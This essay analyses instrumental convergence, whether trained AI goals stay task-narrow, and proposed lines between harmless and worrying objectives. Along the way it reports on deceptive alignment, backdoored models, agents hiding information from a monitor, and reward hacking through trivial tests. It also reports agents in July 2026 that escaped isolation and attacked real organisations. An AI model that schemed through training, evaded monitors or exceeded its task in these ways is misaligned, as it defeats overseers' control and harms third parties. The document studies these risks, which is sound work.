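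Playing good chess and proving a theorem are narrow objectives, but extra resources keep helping with them up to a very large amount, and neither example includes a deadline. A chess program that has to move within a minute has no use for a computer that takes a year to build. Minsky's theorem-proving machine becomes dangerous because it has no instruction for when to stop searching, and because the examples assume it could easily take control of the Earth.

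Bostrom describes an AI whose goal, making at least one paperclip, saturates early. The AI makes one, then takes over the world so that it can keep checking the result and make spares. It does this because it can never be completely sure that it has succeeded, just as Arbital's broomstick can never be completely sure that the cauldron is full.

If a system gets 1 point for a paperclip existing and is 99.9% sure that one exists, certainty would add only 0.001 expected points. Taking over the world to become certain is worthwhile only if the attempt loses it fewer points than that. A tiny penalty for using resources, or a slight interest in anything else the attempt would disturb, would be enough to stop it.

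Carlsmith's earlier post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, uses the paperclip to make this point. He writes that the example's silliness shows how little Bostrom imagines an AI would have to give up to take over the world. He asks the reader to imagine somebody who wants to make one paperclip and also to spend the coming week with their family. Taking over the world would mean a month away, so they stay at home, make the paperclip and accept being slightly less sure that it exists. A defender of Bostrom could reply that a powerful enough machine would manage both, but this assumes an even more powerful machine than the original example did.

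### Agents that can't find the best plan

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove their theorems for an agent that always finds the best plan, which requires it to know how the world works and search through every possibility. No real system can do this. They say the model is unsuited to working out when a bounded agent would begin to strip a region of its resources. "Bounded" here means limited in reasoning, not given a limited task in Drexler's sense.

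They still think the model is informative about very capable systems. If a perfect planner would strip a region, they expect a powerful system that roughly maximises its score to do the same, provided it can work out how. This is reasonable, but it ignores the effort of working out how. A system with limited computing power has to decide which plans to examine. A person fetching a coffee doesn't consider taking over the world first to make sure of getting it, and would reject the idea if it came up. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that limited reasoning may also give an agent an incentive to get more computing power, because it can't think everything through with what it has.

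The model also separates the agent from the world it acts in, so nothing can damage the agent or switch it off unless the model includes special rules for this. The theorems therefore cover taking resources much more fully than avoiding shutdown.

### Useful without being pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects to inferring what a system will do from what would help it. He splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. The first is that certain things, such as money, would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad doesn't dispute that money would help him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Arguments for catastrophe need an even stronger claim,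 that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Thorstad's objection doesn't refute Theorem 2, because an agent that cares about fairness isn't indifferent to the region where the bank stands. In the model's terms, he has a large Δuᵢ for that region, so neither theorem implies that he will rob the bank. He disputes how likely real AI systems are to resemble the indifferent agent. The vending simulations give his distinction some empirical support, since Claude Opus 4.8 largely avoided the deception that earlier models had used under the same profit objective. The simulations also show that models sometimes act on such incentives.

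Part of Thorstad's evidence is weak. He gave GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everybody with tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it can recognise a bad interpretation of its instructions when asked about it, but not what an agent would do in the middle of a long task, when nobody asks and the harmful step is less obvious.

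Thorstad's more technical criticism is of a family of theorems that began with work by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that moves between states, each with a reward, and count how many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states would favour each move. Most shuffles favour moves that keep more options open. Shutdown leaves the agent with no further options, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

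Thorstad answers with a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, each a harmless activity such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. So either designers can neutralise dangerous agents by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that its states are all much the same, in which case the number of states a move leads to doesn't predict much about the agent's choice.

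Thorstad also questions how much we can learn about a particular agent by counting possible rewards. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values of those two outcomes would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one, because his values came from his upbringing, not a random draw. A trained AI system's goals aren't drawn at random either, and how well training selects them is an empirical question that the theorems don't settle.

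### Options that power can't rank

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to convergence. He notes that the region model rests on quite specific assumptions about the world, and uses a more general one. In his model, an agent faces a series of choices and chance events that end in a final outcome. He defines power as the range of probabilities the agent can give to the possible outcomes. An agent gains power when it can still bring about everything it could before and something else as well.

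Tarsney then considers an agent with a randomly generated objective. This agent is more likely to choose an option that strictly adds to its range. If the option extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to do so. This holds for any objective that doesn't value all outcomes equally, including that of a maximiser with a very limited task. The size of the risk the agent would accept depends on how much it stands to gain by its objective, which is close to nothing for the paperclip maker.

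Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank all such options and predict what agents with unknown objectives will choose. His proof compares two options. If there are ten possible outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each.

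| Agent's objective | Score if it rules one outcome out | Score if it makes one outcome likelier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please prefers a better chance of the one good outcome. No single ranking of the two options by power would predict both choices. Predicting which resources a system would go after therefore requires knowing something about its objective.

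The difficulty shrinks when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is at least as good as any alternative for practically every objective, so Tarsney expects it to tempt most maximisers unless they already have good prospects or would lose a great deal by seizing it. He expects this reasoning to have much less predictive value in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from such control and pursuing power carries serious risks.

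One person's gain in power doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so obliging that whoever speaks first gets their way, so each has complete power over the toppings. People compete for power over the same thing when they want different results and won't give way.

Like Thorstad, Tarsney doesn't claim that real systems will have anything like random objectives. He allows that they might acquire an aversion to seeking power, or values close enough to human ones that their power would do no harm. He leaves open how hard it will be for developers to achieve this reliably.

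## Whether a trained system's objective stays as narrow as its task

Thorstad and Tarsney both leave open how far training will shape the objectives of real systems. Even when the training score covers only the task, the system can learn an objective with a broader scope, a longer horizon or a higher saturation point. Drexler's case for bounded services must therefore also assume that training on narrow tasks produces narrow aims.

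### Keys without boxes

In 2022, two groups of researchers described agents that kept their skills in new situations but used them to pursue the wrong goal. They called this goal misgeneralisation. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment by Langosco's group in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key per box. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so every key was worth picking up. In the test, keys outnumbered boxes, but the agent kept competently collecting keys, most of which it could no longer use.

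The score for opening boxes stops rising once every box is open, but the learned objective seems to have had no such limit. Training gave the agent no reason to distinguish the two, because when keys are scarce, an agent that seeks open boxes and one that seeks keys behave in nearly the same way and earn nearly the same reward. Ngo and colleagues suspect that something similar could happen on a larger scale. Many real tasks require resources, so training on many tasks could reinforce acquiring resources as a goal in itself.

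A learned objective can also differ from the score without being broader. Researchers rewarded another agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right-hand end of the level, where the coin had been during training. Running to the right involves no more of the world than collecting the coin.

Ngo and colleagues separate these cases from incompetence in new surroundings because the remedies differ. Suppose a system plans with one learned part that predicts what will happen next and another that estimates how good it would be. Better predictions make an incompetent system more useful, but if the second part is wrong, they only help the system reach the wrong goal more efficiently.

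### Arguments that training widens objectives

Ngo and colleagues think that a system which has learned a general concept will tend to apply it beyond its training cases. A system that learned to follow instructions in short dialogues might follow them in much longer ones, or carry out more ambitious requests. They also argue that training tends to favour solutions that a network can represent simply, and "follow instructions" may be simpler than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". On this argument, a system would have to learn the limit in addition to the concept, and it may never do so if every training example falls within that limit.

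The argument from simplicity is weaker for very narrow systems. A sentence translator that has no representation of next week doesn't need a rule to ignore next week. The argument applies better to a system that already represents calendars, users and its own future runs, because keeping its objective narrow requires excluding them somehow.

Ngo and colleagues cite networks that solved longer versions of the problems they had trained on, but skills don't always extend to longer tasks. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small language model that had mastered four-step workflows completed only 5 of 20 eight-step workflows and none of 20 sixteen-step ones. Larger models completed all 20 at each length when they had trained on that length. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues trained a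 model on 363 long tasks, none of them in software engineering, and its software engineering improved too. It had become better at keeping track of the main goal while fixing smaller problems. Both experiments measured competence, so they show how far skills can spread but not whether a model's aims spread with them.

In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Nate Soares argues that a system that finishes long tasks has to keep steering back towards a target when something gets in its way, and he regards this as wanting in the sense that matters. However, the target may come from the prompt. A coding agent that works around twenty obstacles in an afternoon wants working code in Soares's sense, but this doesn't imply that it wants anything once the code is finished.

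In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that training is a search for a network that scores well, and that the network it finds may itself search for good plans, with its own objective. That objective only has to produce good scores in training, so it may differ from the one used to train the network. Evolution, for example, selected people for leaving descendants, but people plan for many other things.

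Hubinger and colleagues then described how training could favour long horizons over short ones. Suppose a system prefers flattering answers, but its trainers reward accurate ones. If the system cares only about the answer it is giving, it flatters, scores badly, and training changes it. If it cares about all its future answers and understands how training works, it can answer the next thousand questions accurately, so that training leaves its preference alone, and then flatter users for the million after that. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and give it as a reason why a broad misaligned goal might survive training when a narrow version of it would not.

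The argument explains how such a goal could last, but it assumes that the system already has the goal, knows it is in training, and expects the training to end. For experimental evidence, Ngo and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Hubinger and others deliberately taught language models to behave well in training and badly after a certain date. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often persisted through later safety training. Because the researchers taught the models this behaviour, the study doesn't show how often training would produce it by accident.

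### Arguments that training keeps them narrow

Drexler answers these worries by arguing that penalizing a system for the computation it uses strips out modelling and planning unrelated to its task. His report for the Future of Humanity Institute adds that the penalty need not match the real cost of computing, so developers can set it higher to shape the system. Developers can also limit what a system knows by controlling the information it receives, since nobody could reconstruct a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language.

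This works best for the systems Drexler had in mind in 2019. He wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, but a current general-purpose language model can translate, plan routes and write software. Modelling that is irrelevant to one of these tasks is useful for another, so training favors keeping it. Drexler suggests extracting skills from a broad system into a compact one without the rest, which would restore his condition wherever developers are willing to do it.

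A penalty on computation also acts only on what a system does during training. It can remove a habit of planning that uses a lot of computation, but it doesn't discourage a broader aim that requires no extra computation while the system is working on small tasks. Hubinger and colleagues agreed with part of Drexler's case, thinking that a penalty on running time would make learned search less likely.

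Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, makes a different argument based on what training selects for. Evolution selected whole organisms, so every animal descends from ones that survived long enough to reproduce. Training adjusts a network's parameters to do better on tasks, and the system's own survival isn't part of the score. Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing, leaving them somewhat less able to live in the wild. He adds that a system trained to win a game hasn't been trained to want to play often, or to play at all.

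Drexler allows for exceptions. Language models learn from text by people who value their lives and seek power, and may reproduce those patterns when the context prompts them. Reinforcement learning, persistent designs and economic competition could also produce goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour. Drexler calls this contingent agency, and thinks developers can address it through training, design and governance because it depends on particular choices.

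Drexler and Ngo's group disagree less about selection than they seem to. Training that doesn't reward self-preservation doesn't necessarily penalise it either. The argument from Ngo's group requires only that a system with a broad aim can still score well, while Drexler's requires that training usually produce narrow aims. Neither argument establishes how often each outcome occurs, so that has to be measured in experiments.

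### Training with a shorter horizon

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, kept the rewards the same but shortened the period over which each action is credited with them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow later in the episode. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits it only with the reward for that step, which can include an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The discount factor is 0, so later consequences can affect an action's credit only through the overseer.

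In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned up to 1 point for writing correct tests, whether or not they were thorough, and up to 1 point for passing them. Suppose the model's code would pass 60% of a set of thorough tests and all of a set of trivial ones. Under ordinary training, the thorough tests earn a total of 1.6 points and the trivial ones earn 2. Under MONA, the reward for passing the tests doesn't count toward the step of writing them, so both sets earn 1 point at that step and the model gains nothing by writing trivial tests.

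Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced simple tests and high measured scores, but the code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had lower measured scores and better code.

In a second experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The task was designed so that the right decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one. Under MONA, it did about as well as it could without using nationality.

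The third experiment used a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two. Each box adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01, so blocking the camera raises the score if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Farquhar and colleagues varied the agents' horizon, the number of steps that counted. Agents with short horizons behaved as intended if the overseer's estimates were good, and agents with longer ones learned to block the camera. When the estimates were poor, an agent needed a longer horizon to do the job at all, though some setting still gave good results without cheating.

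Farquhar and colleagues also proved that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the episode, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current step. MONA does not remove the incentive to mislead the overseer about that step, or prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that recognises the test inputs. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with the actual results of a fixed decision-making model, the loan agent went back to encoding nationality.

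These experiments show that the training horizon affects which plans a system learns, and that developers can shorten that horizon. They tested the agents on their training tasks, so they don't show what the same agents would pursue elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA removes the incentive for long-term plans that reinforcement learning creates, but can't guarantee that a model won't get such plans from another source. They also expect MONA to lose some performance, since it can't discover good strategies that an overseer wouldn't recognise, and they don't recommend it for current systems.

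### What one model came to follow during training

Two aims that lead to the same behaviour throughout training can lead to different behaviour if a researcher changes what the model believes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used this to test whether a model was following its developers' wishes or the preferences of its grader, the automatic process that scores its work. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set reversed the two. They then gave both copies a task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

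They did this with saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader seemed to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader seemed to reward honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted. The early figures are harder to interpret, because both sets of documents made the early version more honest than before, probably by drawing attention to promises. But the trend also appeared in an average over 14 coding tests, where the model's preference for the grader over users and developers grew during training. Training a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader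 from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Here the learned objective did move away from the task. A score for good code concerns the code, but the objective of a model that follows its grader also includes the grader. The method doesn't measure how far into the future such a model's objective extends. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might seek approval for its own sake, or to avoid modification and protect some other goal. In the first case the objective might end with the episode, while in the second the protected goal outlasts it. Both kinds of model would produce the figures in the table.

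### The incidents of July 2026

AI agents have acted far outside their tasks on real computers. In July, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, some of which were accidentally unsolvable. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

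METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had reached an answer and reject any obtained improperly. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway. METR worked from about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

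Something similar happened later the same month at the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with some of its safeguards switched off, took the other two. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which dates the activity to 25–28 July and describes the attempts as unsuccessful, with no known harm. The actions were more severe than the institute had anticipated, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

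Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", which suggests a system that grants a wish by means nobody intended. Similarly, a reader of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal post by one of the METR investigators, suggested that the system may have just been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator may have been useful for that.

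Benson-Tilsen and Soares's condition for taking outside resources, U(b) > u, makes this explanation plausible. If a task is impossible, honest work scores nothing, so u is zero. Any plan with a chance of passing then has a higher expected score, however far outside the task it reaches, unless the objective also counts the harm the plan causes. Drexler's claim that grabbing resources wastes effort is about at its weakest when the task is impossible and there is no penalty for giving up too late.

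METR found that some agents took part in experiments that could make them fail their own task, in order to produce information for other agents. An agent that cared only about its own score would do this only if it had little to lose. Some of these agents did believe they had already spoiled their chances, which explains part of the behaviour. The remaining agents might have had a somewhat wider aim, such as getting as many agents as possible past the scorer.

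### Why behaviour alone doesn't settle it

A broad objective would explain the July attack too. An agent that wanted AI systems to control more computers would also have looked for other agents, hidden its tracks and broken into a company's systems. But any behaviour is consistent with some world-directed objective, so this doesn't show that the agent had one. In a 2018 post, *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah showed that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Suppose a robot does nothing but twitch, and a utility function assigns 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to all others. The robot maximises that function perfectly.

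Talk of objectives is still useful given Shah's construction, but an objective explains a system's behavior only if it is simpler than a list of what the system did and predicts what the system will do next. Three simple candidate objectives for the July agents all fit what happened during the attack, but they imply different behavior under other conditions.

| Situation | Objective: a pass for this agent | Objective: a pass for every agent in the test | Objective: more computers under AI control |
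| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The task has an easy honest solution | Solves it and finishes | Solves it, then helps others | Solves it, and still looks for access |
| This agent's score is final, but others are still working | No reason to continue | Keeps helping | Keeps looking for access |
| Every score is final | No reason to continue | No reason to continue | Keeps looking for access |

METR's evidence bears on the first row, since the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. This favours the two narrower candidates. The other rows would need new experiments. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked for investigations of this kind to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances.

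An agent with a task-scoped objective has no reason to continue after its task ends, but this is a weak prediction, because an agent may still do something it is indifferent to. The test is sharper if the agent has to give something up. Suppose a task is worth 100 points, and the agent can give up 5 of them for lasting access to a second computer that arrives only after the task is over. An agent with a task-scoped objective should refuse to give up any points. An agent that gives up 5 points but refuses to give up 20 acts as if the access were worth between 5 and 20 points. Researchers could repeat the offer with something useless, to check that the agent doesn't accept every offer, and could compare versions of one model from different stages of training. If later versions gave up more points for the access, that would be direct evidence that training was widening the objective.

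Models often recognise tests, though. Højmark and colleagues describe OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treating a choice between its grader's preferences and its user's as a test, and choosing the user's. Partly to avoid this, they taught models new beliefs through documents instead of the prompt. An agent with a long-term aim has a reason to refuse the second computer if it suspects it is being watched, since accepting might lead its developers to retrain it. So paying for the computer is stronger evidence about an agent's aims than refusing it.

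## Proposed dividing lines and how sharp each one is

Tests such as offering a system a second computer can reveal something about what it is pursuing, but researchers also need to decide where harmless objectives stop and worrying ones begin. Writers on AI risk have suggested or assumed at least five dividing lines.

A good line would be precise, stay in the same place as systems became more capable, and allow a developer to check which side of it a trained system was on. The same five cases can test each line: translating one sentence, filing a test expense claim, repairing a bug until the tests pass, reaching the largest bank balance in a year, and minimising cancer deaths worldwide.

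### Value only in the output

An objective places value only in the output if nothing the output causes can change the score. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, gives the example of a model that values the honesty of its answer but not anything the answer causes.

The sentence translator is inside this line, and so is the bug-fixing system if it can't change the tests. The bank balance and cancer deaths objectives are outside it. The expense claim is a borderline case. Its score depends on the effects of the agent's clicks, because the checking program reads several websites after the agent stops clicking, but a developer could reasonably call the completed claim the output.

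Helpfulness is a more common borderline case, because developers often reward chat models for it. An explanation of a tax form can be helpful because it is clear and correct, which is a property of the text, or because the reader goes on to pay the right tax weeks later.

Greater capability moves an objective across this line only if the score depends on something that can still change. The soil-moisture forecaster's objective, for example, crosses the line once farmers act on the forecasts. The translator's objective does not cross it, because nothing can change the sentence the translator has already received.

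However, outside resources can be useful to systems on both sides of this line. Minsky's theorem-proving machine has the sole objective of producing a proof, which is an output, yet more computers would help it until it finished the proof. An output-only objective gives a system no reason to interfere with what happens after delivery, but it may give the system a reason to gather resources beforehand.

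A developer can tell whether a scoring rule has this property by reading it. To test a learned objective, the developer could request the same translation twice, once adding that a good translation will lead the client to cancel the service. If the translation were worse with that information, the system would be responding to consequences. An unchanged translation would be weaker evidence that the system ignores consequences, because it might not believe the added information.

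### Final goals that "concern the future"

Bostrom's original argument for self-preservation requires only a final goal that extends some way into the future. Drexler works from Bostrom's later book, which requires that the agent's final goals "concern the future". But Drexler's summary of the argument sets a much stricter condition, because it limits the convergent subgoals to goals of "indefinite scope and duration".

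These conditions classify the bank balance objective differently. It concerns the future, because December's sales count towards it, but it covers a definite period of one year, so the higher bar would class it as harmless. Yet Claude Fable 5, pursuing that kind of objective, planned to make a rival dependent on it.

Every case meets the lower bar, read literally, since even the translator's sentence is a second in the future when the system starts work. A workable version would count only outcomes that occur after the system delivers its output. The translation, the expense claim and the bug repair would then be on the harmless side, and the bank balance and the cancer deaths would not. A rain forecaster is borderline. Its score depends on tomorrow's weather, but running tomorrow would not help it, because nothing it did then could improve today's forecast.

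An intelligent system can have a goal that stops at an arbitrary time. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be excellent at planning. A system could likewise plan well and be indifferent to everything after five o'clock on Friday. Whether a goal concerns the future therefore depends on the goal's content, not on how capable the system is.

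Checking the content in a trained system is harder. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) adapted experiments on human patience to have language models choose between sooner and later options, and measured how far prompts could shift their choices. Some reasoning models, including DeepSeek-Reasoner, chose later options when the prompt encouraged attention to the future, so a horizon measured this way would partly reflect the prompt. A more direct check would find the horizon inside the network. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes its work as initial steps towards breaking down concepts that come in amounts, such as time. Earlier research had concentrated on two-sided contrasts.

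### Goals that end with the training episode

Carlsmith draws his line at the training episode. The systems that worry him most, which he calls schemers, have goals that reach beyond the episode and behave well in training to advance those goals. Where this line falls depends on what counts as an episode, and *Scheming AIs* distinguishes two meanings of the term.

An intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation, that developers choose to call an episode and reward at its end. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, uses "episode" in roughly this way, to mean one complete attempt at a task that ends in success, failure or a time-out. An incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training directly penalises a model for not optimising. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July, an incentivized episode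 could last no more than six months, because results after 1 July could not have affected the model, and it could be much shorter.

The period that developers call an episode can differ from the period over which training gives an agent incentives. Suppose that each day an agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and that the developers call each day an episode. An agent whose incentives ended with the day would learn to take the point. Carlsmith describes experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which simple agents trained with one standard method did learn this. Some agents trained with Q-learning, another standard method, instead learned to give points to the next day's agent almost 90% of the time, even though Q-learning was supposed to ignore rewards from later episodes.

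Carlsmith doesn't claim that his definition is precise. One difficult case is a company that rewards a model today for actions that seem likely to raise profits over ten years. If the company's judgement were good enough, the model might score best by really pursuing long-term profit, even though no ten-year result had affected its training. Carlsmith would still say that this goal reaches beyond the episode, but he notes that with perfect predictions, training would change the model in the same way as if the company had waited ten years for the results.

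Another difficulty is that Carlsmith measures episodes in calendar time, but a model might count steps, clicks or words instead. A goal limited to 100 clicks could end within a minute in training but last a week with a user who is slow to reply.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) puts the boundary in a slightly different place. In its account, one condition for a system to deceive its trainers is that its objective "extends across parameter updates", the changes that training makes to the network. Without such an objective, a system with the wrong goal has no reason to influence those changes, so it pursues that goal openly.

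They illustrate this with an agent on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B. It runs five times, and training can change it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B in a training run, training changes its goal to A for good. An agent that wants to reach B in as many of the five runs as possible does best by going to A twice and then B three times.

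The example can also show how far past an update the objective has to extend. The table gives the number of visits to B if only the first few runs count.

| Runs that count | Visits to B if the agent goes there at once | Visits to B if it waits for training to end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 |

Extending an objective across a parameter update is necessary for this kind of deception but not sufficient. An objective that covers two runs already extends across an update, but deception is advantageous only if the objective covers at least four. With ten training runs, it would have to cover at least twelve.

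The boundary is also less clear once a system is in use. *Breaking down the training/deployment dichotomy* points out that training and deployment differ in several ways, and a situation can resemble training in some ways and deployment in others. A commenter on Richard Ngo's post *distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* gives the example of KataGo, a strong Go program that keeps training while people use it. The same commenter expects some future agents to have fixed parameters but keep written notes. Such an agent could use its notes to carry a plan from one session to the next.

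If an episode is one attempt at a task, the translation, the expense claim and the bug repair fall inside Carlsmith's line, and the cancer deaths fall outside it. The bank balance is also inside if each training episode is a simulated year, even though agents deceived suppliers within a single simulated year. Harmful objectives can fall inside the line because Carlsmith drew it to separate systems that have reason to deceive their trainers from systems that don't. He expects that a system that wants only the reward from the current episode would still try to seize control of the reward process if it got the chance.

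His borderline case is a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem. Its goal might be to solve the problem within those five minutes, or for somebody to solve it. Training would penalise a model that spent the five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century. But it would give the same reward to two models that worked on the problem, even if only one model's goal still applied after the five minutes.

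Greater capability doesn't move the end of the episode, though developers may lengthen episodes to teach longer tasks. But it does make it harder to check whether a model's goals extend past that point. Carlsmith suggests offering a model that likes gold coins a choice between some coins now and more coins after the episode, then training against the choice to wait. This should work on a model that doesn't yet know it is in training, but one that does know might take the coins now to protect its long-term goal. He also suggests telling a model truthfully that bad behaviour will earn a reward in this episode. A model that wants only that reward has reason to misbehave openly, while a schemer has reason to behave well.

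### Horizons too short to gain power

The fourth line uses the earlier comparison of an objective's horizon H with the time T needed to get a resource plus the time c/g the resource then takes to make up for what was used to get it. An objective is inside the line if H is less than T + c/g for every resource within the system's reach. The line is exact for a given system in a given setting, and unlike the lines above, it directly tracks the incentive to take resources.

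The translation falls inside the line, and the bank balance and the cancer deaths fall outside it. Where the expense claim and the bug repair fall depends on the system and its surroundings. An hour may be too short to take over a company's network but long enough to find a password in an open file. The definition of "power" therefore needs to set a minimum amount, or almost every task that lasts more than a few seconds will fall outside.

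A day of trading is a good borderline case. Drexler describes a system with internet access whose objective is to move as much money as possible into certain accounts. It could bet that a price will fall, known as taking a short position, and then profit by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. A false news story can move a share price within minutes, so a horizon of a few hours could be long enough for a system able to plant one.

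This line shifts with capability more than any of the others. Bostrom argues that resources are worth taking when technology makes them easy to get and use. His extreme example is a self-copying spacecraft, since one successful launch could eventually lead to the settlement of much of the observable universe. With such technology, even a system whose goals concerned only its home planet might gather resources from distant stars to build better defences for the planet or computers to plan its use. He allows that expansion may not be worthwhile for a system that lacks such technology or has equally powerful rivals.

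Bostrom also argues that fading weights need not stop a system that is already expanding. A system that discounts the future places little value now on the resources a probe would collect in 100 million years, but it also gives little weight to the resources needed to launch that probe, because the launch is just as far in the future. Fading weights can therefore make a first investment unattractive without setting a date after which expansion stops.

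Tests can show that this line is nearer than developers thought, but they can't show that it is far away. If testers get a system to take over a second computer in three hours, T is at most three hours for that resource. If they fail, T may be longer, or they may have missed a quicker way.

### Objectives that saturate

Saturation can serve as a safety line only if the client has already supplied enough resources that more would not help.

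The translation, the expense claim and the bug repair are usually inside, because each has a best result that the system can reach. The bank balance and the cancer deaths are outside. A bug that the system can't repair honestly is borderline. The score for repairing it has a maximum, but a system that can't reach that maximum with its own tools may still gain from using somebody else's. Agents given the impossible cybersecurity problems of July 2026 were in this position.

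Bostrom's 2012 paper contains an earlier example similar to the single paperclip, a system that makes exactly 32 paperclips. He says it could then keep testing them forever, provided that gathering resources for the tests has no relevant downside for the system.

An example shows how much depends on this condition. Suppose success is worth 1 point, there is a 1% chance of an undetected fault, and each batch of tests halves that chance. The first batch adds 0.005 expected points, and each later batch adds half as much as the one before. If running a batch deducts 0.0001 points, the system stops after six, because the seventh would add only about 0.00008. If better technology makes the deduction a thousand times smaller, the system stops after sixteen batches, and with no deduction it never stops.

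In this example, a thousandfold fall in cost adds only ten batches, whereas under the horizon formula, making a resource cheaper and quicker to get could bring objectives with much shorter horizons over the line. Greater capability can also have the opposite effect, because a better system may need fewer resources to reach its ceiling. Saturation therefore seems to be a steadier dividing line than the horizon, at least while extra resources cost the system something.

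Developers can test whether a specified objective has saturated by doubling a system's budget and seeing whether the score rises. The learned objective may saturate much later, as with the agent that kept collecting keys after it had run out of boxes. Developers would not have detected that problem from the agent's training score.

### The lines side by side

| Line | Inside | Outside | Borderline | Does capability move it? | Can a developer check it? |
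| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value only in the output | Translation, bug repair | Bank balance, cancer deaths; expense claim unclear | A helpful answer | Only if the score depends on something that can still change | Yes for the score, partly for the learned objective |
| No final goal about the time after delivery | Translation, expense claim, bug repair | Bank balance, cancer deaths | A rain forecast | No | Poorly, since prompts shift the results |
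| No goal beyond the training episode | Translation, expense claim, bug repair; bank balance if episodes last a year | Cancer deaths | A maths problem after time runs out | Not directly | Best before the model knows it is in training |
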